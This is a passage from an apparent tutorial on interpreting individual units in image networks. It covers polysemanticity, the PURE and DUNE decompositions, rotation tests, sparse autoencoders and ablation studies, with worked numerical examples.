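CLIP learned from captions, so it tends to separate things that people would describe with different words. A unit may not make the same distinctions. For example, unit 271 in Dreyer and colleagues' 50-layer ResNet responds to toy windmills and dog ears. CLIP puts these in separate clusters, but the unit seems to respond to the triangular shape they share. Another unit appears to detect lines that spread outwards from a point, but CLIP groups its patches by the kind of object they show, such as dogs.

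Calling either unit polysemantic would misdescribe the network being studied because of the influence of a different network. The choice of model also affects Gupta and Kumar's scores. When they recomputed D for 200 units with another text encoder, the new scores had a correlation of only 0.21 with the original ones.

One check is to repeat the clustering using embeddings from a model trained on images without captions, such as DINOv2. If the clusters change, they depend on the embedding. Another check is to test the shared pattern directly with plain drawn triangles. If these activate unit 271 as strongly as windmills and dog ears do, one pattern is enough to explain its responses.

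### Splitting a unit by what feeds it

PURE avoids using an outside model to form the clusters. It looks at which units in the layer below produced each activation, on the assumption that different patterns reach the unit by different routes. The contribution of lower unit i to unit k is

R_i = A_i × ∂A_k / ∂A_i

where A is the activation. If unit k computes a simple weighted sum, this is the lower unit's activation multiplied by its weight. Here is an invented unit with three inputs:

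| Lower unit | Weight | Activation, letters | Contribution, letters | Activation, orca | Contribution, orca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | | | 9 | | 10 |

The totals, 9 and 10, are similar, but the contributions are (8, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 9). PURE computes such a list for each of the 100 images that activate the unit most strongly, then groups the lists with k-means. Each cluster becomes a "virtual" unit, and PURE assigns a new image to the cluster whose contributions are most similar to the image's own.

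Using contributions also reduces the effect of irrelevant parts of the photograph on the comparison. One unit in the ResNet responds to vegetation on the horizon. An older method, which clusters the activations of the whole layer, treats two of this unit's images as very different if one also contains a boat and the other an aeroplane. The boat and the aeroplane contribute little to this unit, so they have little effect on PURE's comparison.

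Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on ResNets with 34, 50 and 101 layers. As measured by CLIP, PURE's clusters were better separated than those of the older method and almost as well separated as clusters formed from DINOv2 embeddings. In the 50-layer network, splitting made a large difference for a few hundred of the 2,048 units, so they conclude that most units are closer to having a single meaning. However, three of the five units they picked at random looked polysemantic. CLIP's mistake with unit 271 also casts some doubt on using it to evaluate the clusters.

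Different contributions from lower units don't always mean different patterns. A dog-head unit might combine one lower unit for heads facing left with another for heads facing right. PURE would then split the dog-head unit in two, although "dog head" describes both clusters. PURE also sometimes groups photographs by category even when the unit responds to something more general.

### Turning the clusters into separate units

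PURE labels a unit's responses but leaves the network unchanged. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) replaces the unit with several subunits that add up to the original. Like PURE, it clusters contributions, but it uses the HDBSCAN algorithm, which determines the number of clusters automatically and can leave ambiguous responses out.

DUNE then divides the weights. If one input contributes much more to one cluster than to the others, that cluster's subunit gets the whole weight. Otherwise, the subunits share it equally. In the example above, the letter subunit would get weights of 2, 0.5 and 0, and the orca subunit 0, 0.5 and 3:

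| Image | Letter subunit | Orca subunit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 8.5 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Orca | 0.5 | 9.5 | 10 |

The sums equal the original totals for any image because the weights of the subunits add up to the original weights. The network adds the subunits together before rectification, so its output doesn't change.

Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with other methods on the last layer of a DINOv2 vision transformer. Several of the other methods were sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn a new set of features for a whole layer. Coherence measures how similar a unit's strongest images are. The simulation score measures how well a single concept predicts the unit's activation over the whole image set, including weak responses. The last column is the share of the variation in the original activations that each method preserves.

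| Method | Coherence | Simulation score | ImageNet accuracy | Variation preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% | 100% |
| Vanilla SAE | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6% | 47.8% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3% | 99.97% |
| TopK SAE | 47.6 | 26.7 | 82.2% | 88.6% |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% | 100% |

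DUNE's accuracy follows from the arithmetic, so the first two columns are more informative. It leads on both, although its simulation score is only slightly higher than the Archetypal SAE's. When three vision-language models judged the coherence of the most strongly activating images, DUNE came second to Semi-NMF, an older decomposition method that lowered accuracy to 78.3%. The coherence score relies on DINOv2's representation of the images, so it could have the same kind of bias as CLIP.

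DUNE treats each unit separately, so subunits of different units may duplicate each other. The subunits are also active on most images and can have negative activations, which makes them harder to interpret than features that are usually zero. The paper covers only fully connected layers and 1 × 1 convolutions. AlexNet's conv5 uses 3 × 3 kernels, but each activation before rectification is still a weighted sum, so one could probably divide its 1,728 weights in the same way.

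### Random directions and rotated axes

All of these methods start from single units. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, questioned that starting point. They compared the images that activate a unit most with the images that score highest on a random combination of units:

score(x) = v₁φ₁(x) + v₂φ₂(x) + … + vₙφₙ(x)

φ₁(x) is the activation of the first unit for image x, and the weights v are random. For example, activations of 5, 0 and 2 with weights of 0.6, −0.5 and 0.6 give a score of 4.2. Setting one weight to 1 and the rest to 0 gives the activation of a single unit.

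On handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, while those for one random combination of units shared a loop at the lower left. On AlexNet, the top images for both single units and combinations also appeared to have something in common. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's activations as a whole rather than in individual units.

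Szegedy and colleagues' evidence was a few rows of images that they judged by eye. Almost any score might look meaningful in this test, because images that a network represents similarly get similar scores on every combination of units. The researchers themselves note that the highest-scoring images don't explain what happens on other inputs.

The Network Dissection paper tested the claim on a whole image set, using the random mixtures of conv5 units that matched 80% fewer concepts than the originals. The mixtures come from rotating the layer's 256 axes, one for each unit. For two units with activations a and b, a rotation by an angle θ gives

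a′ = a cos θ + b sin θ
b′ = −a sin θ + b cos θ

Rotating by −θ recovers a and b exactly, so no information is lost. Zhou and colleagues found that the units matched fewer concepts as the rotation increased. They repeated the full rotation ten times on two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number fell in both. If Szegedy and colleagues were right, the rotated units should have matched about as many concepts as the original ones.

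Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above pool5 with and without a rotation, and reached 51.7% and 51.9% accuracy on scene recognition. A network can therefore be about as accurate with units that are much harder to name.

One example from the rotation test helps reconcile the two papers. The top patches of a rotated head unit looked very consistent, but the unit's IoU over the whole image set was lower than that of the best original head unit. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at top images, where this difference doesn't show.

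We might also expect single units to be special because rectification acts on each unit separately, and applying it to combinations of units instead would change what the network computes. Barez and colleagues call a set of axes singled out in this way a privileged basis. But the rotation test compares units only with random combinations, so carefully chosen combinations could still be easier to name.

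### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders search for such combinations. An SAE turns a layer's activations h into a longer list of features z, then tries to reconstruct h from z. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|z_i|

where ĥ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises errors, and the second pushes most of the features towards zero. In the example with four units and six patterns, an ideal SAE would learn six features, one for each pair. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

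Early results on vision models were encouraging. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to image patches in CLIP and DINOv2 and proposed testing the features with controlled experiments. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reported valid and interpretable features.

The comparison by Bağcı and colleagues is more mixed. Three of the SAEs in the table have simulation scores of 27 to 33, against 10.5 for the original units, so a single concept predicts their features much better. The vanilla SAE scores no better than the original units, and the JumpReLU SAE scores worse. Whether features are easier to name than units therefore depends on the type of SAE. The three higher-scoring SAEs also lose 1.4 to 3 percentage points of accuracy, so their features don't fully describe what the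 network uses.

It is also unclear how to measure whether a feature is easy to name. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* adapts a score from research on language models:

1. An image-captioning model describes every patch of the images.
2. A language model sees the captions and activations for five of a feature's top ten images, and explains what the feature responds to.
3. From this explanation, a language model predicts the activation of each patch in the other five top images and in five random ones.
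4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

A user study supported this score. The usual measures for SAEs, such as sparsity and reconstruction error, did not correlate with it or with each other, so a very sparse SAE with accurate reconstructions may still have features that nobody can name.

Half of the images in step 3 are top images, so the score may favour explanations that are too general. Tests that change one visual attribute at a time would be stricter, but *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points out that they often need hard-to-obtain pairs of images that differ only in that attribute.

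SAEs may still be fairer than single units for comparing networks. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) uses them for this purpose, citing evidence that superposition affects some networks more than others. A network whose units are harder to name than another's may represent equally clear patterns but share more of them between units.

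## Testing what the network uses the unit for

A unit can have an accurate name and still make little difference to the network's output. Replacing all of AlexNet's weights from fc6 onwards with random numbers would leave the network unable to classify images, but every pool5 unit would keep the same top regions, because its activations depend only on the layers up to pool5.

The pool5 unit's 1,728 incoming weights and the layers before them determine what activates it. The effect of its activation depends on fc6, where each of 4,096 units has a separate weight for each of the pool5 unit's 36 positions, for a total of 147,456 outgoing weights. Naming methods are based only on what activates the unit. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* explicitly defines the task as a search for the concept most similar to the unit's activation. Image edits,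 such as removing the barometer in the experiment by Zaigrajew and colleagues or swapping patches between clusters, also test only what activates the unit.

What activates a unit can differ from what the network uses it for. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) analyses the patterns that make a language model neuron fire separately from the concepts the neuron promotes in the output. To study what the network uses a unit for, researchers use *ablation*, which means removing the unit, or part of its information, and measuring what the network loses.

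### What pool5 carries as a whole

Girshick and colleagues trained linear classifiers for the 20 PASCAL classes on the output of each of AlexNet's last three layers. These are the mAP scores on VOC 2007, before and after fine-tuning the network:

| Layer | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool5 | 44.2% | 47.3% | 3.1 |
| fc6 | 46.2% | 53.1% | 6.9 |
| fc7 | 44.7% | 54.2% | 9.5 |

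Before fine-tuning, pool5 features work almost as well for detection as those from later layers, although computing them takes only 6% of the network's parameters. Removing fc7, which has 16.8 million parameters, raises the score slightly. Pool5 also beats an older detector based on hand-designed edge features, which scored 33.7%.

Fine-tuning helps the later layers much more than pool5. Girshick and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to non-linear classifiers learned on top of pool5's general features, and add that fc6 can model many combinations of those features.

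An example shows why combinations help. Suppose one pool5 unit responds to dogs' heads and another to their tails. A good dog detector should accept a head on the left with a tail on the right, or the reverse, but reject a region with two heads or two tails. No weighted sum of the two units' activations on the left and right can do this. If both correct pairs score above a threshold, the four weighted activations total more than twice the threshold, so either the two heads or the two tails must also score above it.

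Two fc6 units solve the problem. One adds the activations for a left head and a right tail and subtracts 15, and the other does the same for a right head and a left tail. If each part gives an activation of 10, a correct pair yields 20 − 15 = 5 in one of the units. Two heads give each unit 10 − 15 = −5, which rectification turns into zero.

The benefit varies by class. After fine-tuning, using fc7 instead of pool5 raises AP by 14.3 points for boats and 13.0 for dogs, but only 4.1 for cars and 2.0 for sheep. These scores are consistent with learned combinations, but they don't show which combinations fc6 learned. They also measure what a new classifier can extract from pool5, which may be more than AlexNet's own later layers use.

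### Removing strength or position

A pool5 unit's output on one crop contains two kinds of information, how strongly it responds and where. Agrawal and colleagues removed each in turn and trained linear classifiers on what was left. The second column shows the effect on an invented unit with only four positions:

| Change | Activations 0, 12, 3, 0 become | Detection mAP | Classification mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
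| None | 0, 12, 3, 0 | 47.6% | 65.6% |
| Keep only whether the unit fired | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 45.7% | 60.8% |
| Shuffle the positions | 3, 0, 0, 12 | not tested | 59.5% |
| Keep only the highest activation | 12 | 25.4% | 62.5% |

Each image gets a different shuffle, but within an image the shuffle moves all 256 units in the same way, so units that were active at the same place stay together.

Discarding position nearly halves the detection score. A detector has to distinguish a rectangle that fits the dog from one that cuts off its legs, and both may contain a face that activates the same unit equally strongly. Classification, which only requires deciding whether the photograph contains a dog, loses 3.1 points. A similar test on ImageNet lowered accuracy from 43.2% to 41.5%. The name "dog face" therefore describes most of the information that classification requires from such a unit, but it leaves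 out the face's position in the crop, which detection also requires.

Agrawal and colleagues call the loss from discarding activation strength negligible. That is fair for detection, where the loss is 1.9 points, but for classification it is 4.8 points, more than the loss from discarding position. Even so, the classifiers do surprisingly well without activation strength, which determines a unit's top regions.

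There are two reasons for caution. A strong pattern probably activates several neighbouring positions, so the number of ones in the grid may still indicate strength. The classifiers were also new, and the change might harm AlexNet's own fc6 more, because it learned its weights from the full activations.

### Selective units and overall accuracy

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) asked whether the units that respond mainly to one class are the ones a network needs most. They tested a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. In the convolutional networks, they set a unit's whole activation map to zero, left everything else unchanged, and measured how much the loss on test images increased. They compared this with the unit's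 selectivity, which is the CCMAS score from the Monarch example, computed for the class that activates the unit most. (It is the difference between the mean activations for that class and for all others, divided by their sum.)

A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. The rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from removing the unit was 0.095 for the digit network and −0.428 for the CIFAR-10 network, where more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no correlation. On ImageNet, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading, and that such units may even harm performance.

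But a unit can have a clear meaning without being highly selective for one class. Suppose a text unit has a mean activation of 10 for the 300 ImageNet classes whose photographs often contain writing, and 1 for the other 700. Its class selectivity is 0.46, compared with 0.82 for a unit with a mean of 10 for one class and 1 for the rest. Yet the text unit could still detect text perfectly. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure selectivity for features such as text, and that their results may not apply to that kind of selectivity.

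### Large losses in a few classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment on AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet, and also recorded accuracy for each class. One conv5 unit in their scene-trained AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy by 50 points for waterfalls, and also lowered it for fountains and hot springs.

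One unit in the ImageNet-trained AlexNet, especially relevant to the R-CNN text unit, responds to trade signs on a white background. Removing it mainly hurt recognition of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. All three often carry lettering, so the network apparently uses the unit to recognise objects by the writing on them. A name such as "sign" describes the unit's top regions well, but few readers would guess from it that the unit helps the network recognise pop bottles.

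For more than half of the conv5 units in the scene network, removing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 percentage points. Each class has 200 test images, so that is at least 20 more mistakes. Almost any change to a network will noticeably hurt the worst-hit of 365 classes, so this figure needs a baseline. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's axes at random, removed one rotated direction at a time, and found smaller losses in the worst-hit class. The damage is therefore partly specific to the network's own units.

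They also tested whether a unit's meaning predicts its use. Using the conv5 units of three scene-trained AlexNets, they trained a simple classifier to predict which scene class would suffer most from a unit's removal, given the unit's IoU with every concept in the Network Dissection collection. On two other AlexNets, the classifier was right for 38.7% of the units, compared with 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes. A unit's match with labelled concepts is therefore quite informative about its use, though the predicted class is still wrong for most units.

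### How both results can hold

With the same number of test images in each class, the overall loss is the average of the class losses. For the bed unit, youth hostels and bedrooms together contribute (23 + 15) / 365 = 0.10 points, about half of the overall drop. Compare this with an invented unit that helps every class a little:

| Unit | Loss by class | Overall loss | Largest class loss |
|---|---|---|---|
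| Bed unit, counting only its two worst classes | 23 and 15 points | 0.10 | 23 |
| Invented edge unit | 0.5 points in all 365 classes | 0.50 | 0.5 |

The edge unit is about five times as important as the bed unit when measured by overall accuracy, but the bed unit is 46 times as important when measured by the largest loss on any single class. Morcos and colleagues used an overall measure, which ranks units like the edge unit higher.

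Zhou and colleagues found both patterns in a single network. In the scene-trained AlexNet, removing a more selective unit tended to cause less damage overall but more damage to the worst-hit class. The two measurements are therefore compatible, but they undermine the suggestion that selective units are useless or harmful, since a bedroom classifier benefits from a bed unit.

Training methods also affect the results. Morcos and colleagues mostly used batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, and found that it makes units less selective. Zhou and colleagues found that it also reduces the largest class losses. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, had a stronger effect when they applied it to conv5. The class losses shrank, they found far fewer nameable units with Network Dissection, and accuracy fell by 2 points. A network that can't rely on any particular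 unit seems to spread information out, making individual units harder to name.

### Removing the units behind one scene

Bau and colleagues removed groups of units from the scene-trained VGG-16 in which they had counted object and part concepts. To find the most important units for a class, they first removed each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer one at a time and measured how much worse the network did on training images. They then tested the group removals on new images, so that units that only happened to matter for the training images would not inflate the result.

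For ski resorts, the four most important units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table gives the accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing scores 50%, and the accuracy at naming all 365 classes, where guessing scores 0.27%:

| Units removed | Ski resort or not | All classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
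| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 units eliminates almost all of the network's ability to recognise ski resorts but hardly affects its recognition of other scenes. The last row shows the reverse test, which keeps only those 20 units. They are nearly enough to recognise ski resorts but useless for most other classes.

This result was typical. On average across all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 units lowered it by only 3.6 points.

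Zeroing the important units may do part of its damage by lowering the score for the class rather than by removing information. These units are mostly positively correlated with their class, so doing so would lower the ski resort score for every image. The remaining units might still give ski resorts a higher score than other snowy scenes, but not high enough for the network to choose "ski resort". Retraining a classifier on the other 492 units would measure how much information they contain.

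Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many classes match concepts better than units important to one class or none. This makes sense for a snow unit, which helps the network recognize ski resorts, glaciers and other winter scenes. The finding helps explain why class selectivity is a poor measure of how meaningful a unit is.

What a unit does is clearest in networks that generate images, because the effect is visible in the picture. When Bau and colleagues removed 20 tree units from a network that draws churches, more than half of the tree area disappeared, and the network drew the parts of the buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating door units added doors in plausible places, such as where a window had been, but not in the sky. Even in image-generating networks, a unit's effect depends on the other units' activity.

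### Recent causal tests of names

Several recent papers compare removing named units with removing random ones. In *NeurFlow* (2025), masking the units identified as "core concept neurons" in a late layer of GoogLeNet reduced accuracy to almost zero, while masking random units had little effect. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that zeroing 26 units specific to classical music and jazz in an audio network affected genre classification more than zeroing random units.

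Random units are a weak baseline because many of them may be inactive on the test inputs. A better comparison would use units that are equally active but have unrelated names.

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) uses a stricter control. It studies a network trained on number puzzles, in which some neurons appear to make the network fill in a particular cell. The researchers chose 1,000 boards with two cells that each allowed only one digit. They fixed the neurons for one cell at their average activation and measured both cells in the same run. The probability of the correct digit in that cell fell by 0.59, and its score before conversion to a probability fell by 11.4. The score for the other cell rose by only 0.66.

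*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) proposes a measure for such comparisons called ablation specificity, which is the drop in the target output divided by the average change in the other outputs. A value near 1 means the ablation affected the target about as much as it affected the other outputs on average. The puzzle result has an ablation specificity of about 11.4 / 0.66 = 17.

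One could run a similar test on the unit that responds to trade signs by removing it and seeing how the class scores for pop bottle and dog change on photographs that contain both. If only the pop bottle score falls, general damage to the network can't be the reason.

A unit with several meanings needs a narrower intervention. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) removes only the range of activations associated with one concept, instead of the whole neuron. This works best if the ranges are far apart. The unit in the earlier example averages 10 for letters and 8 for orcas, with a standard deviation of 2 for both. Removing its activations from 8 to 12 would erase 68% of the letter responses but also 48% of the orca responses.

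Other new tests examine how the input affects a unit, and they correct mistakes that top regions can cause. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced which image patches cause a feature to activate in CLIP. One feature looked like a detector for open mouths but also needed eyes and a nose. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes units that respond to the absence of a pattern, and confirms this by inserting the pattern and showing that it inhibits the unit. If a unit responded to lawns without people, its top regions would show only lawns and wouldn't suggest that adding a person lowers the activation.

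### When ablation misleads

A small effect of removing a unit doesn't prove that the network ignores it, because other units may carry the same information. The Mechanical Turk study found 15 dog units in the pool5 layer of an ImageNet network, so removing one of them may change little even if the network relies heavily on the group. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) also describes later components in language models that partly compensate for the removal of an earlier one.

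*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) gives an example of redundancy. Removing a single unit that distinguishes grammatical words such as "the" from content words had a negligible effect on a language model's predictions. The researchers then removed the distinction from the whole layer by subtracting the corresponding direction from its activations. This harmed the predictions 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size.

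Subtracting a direction from the activations in a layer like pool5 can produce negative values, which a rectified unit can never output. Suppose two dog units both have activations of 12, and we remove the direction in which both increase equally. Both activations become 0, as intended. But if the activations are 12 and 0, they become 6 and −6. Setting a group of units to zero, as Bau and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

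A large effect can also be misleading. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways ablation harms a network. *Deletion* removes information about the input. *Spoofing* inserts false information, which may make the network treat the input as a different one or produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Setting the bed unit to zero does both, because the later layers lose the evidence of a bed and receive the same value as for a room without one.

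To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

M(x) is the network's normal output for input x, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between the two outputs. For a pool5 unit, a would be a grid of 36 numbers. Since a* is the same for every input, it contains no information about the particular image, so any extra damage from another fixed value must come from spoofing.

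In a sentence-completion task on GPT-2 small, an early language model, replacing the median component's activation with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, and 33.0% as much as replacing it with its average. Most of the component's apparent importance under zeroing therefore came from the false value.

The problem is probably smaller in pool5. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a component of a language model. A rectified unit, however, outputs zero whenever its pattern is absent, and 72% of pool5 outputs are zero. Morcos and colleagues found that, in their CIFAR-10 networks, fixing units at their average did more damage than setting them to zero. Still, zero at all 36 positions signals that the pattern is absent. Some of the 23-point loss for youth hostels may come from that signal, and repeating the experiment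 with the best constant instead of zero would show how much.
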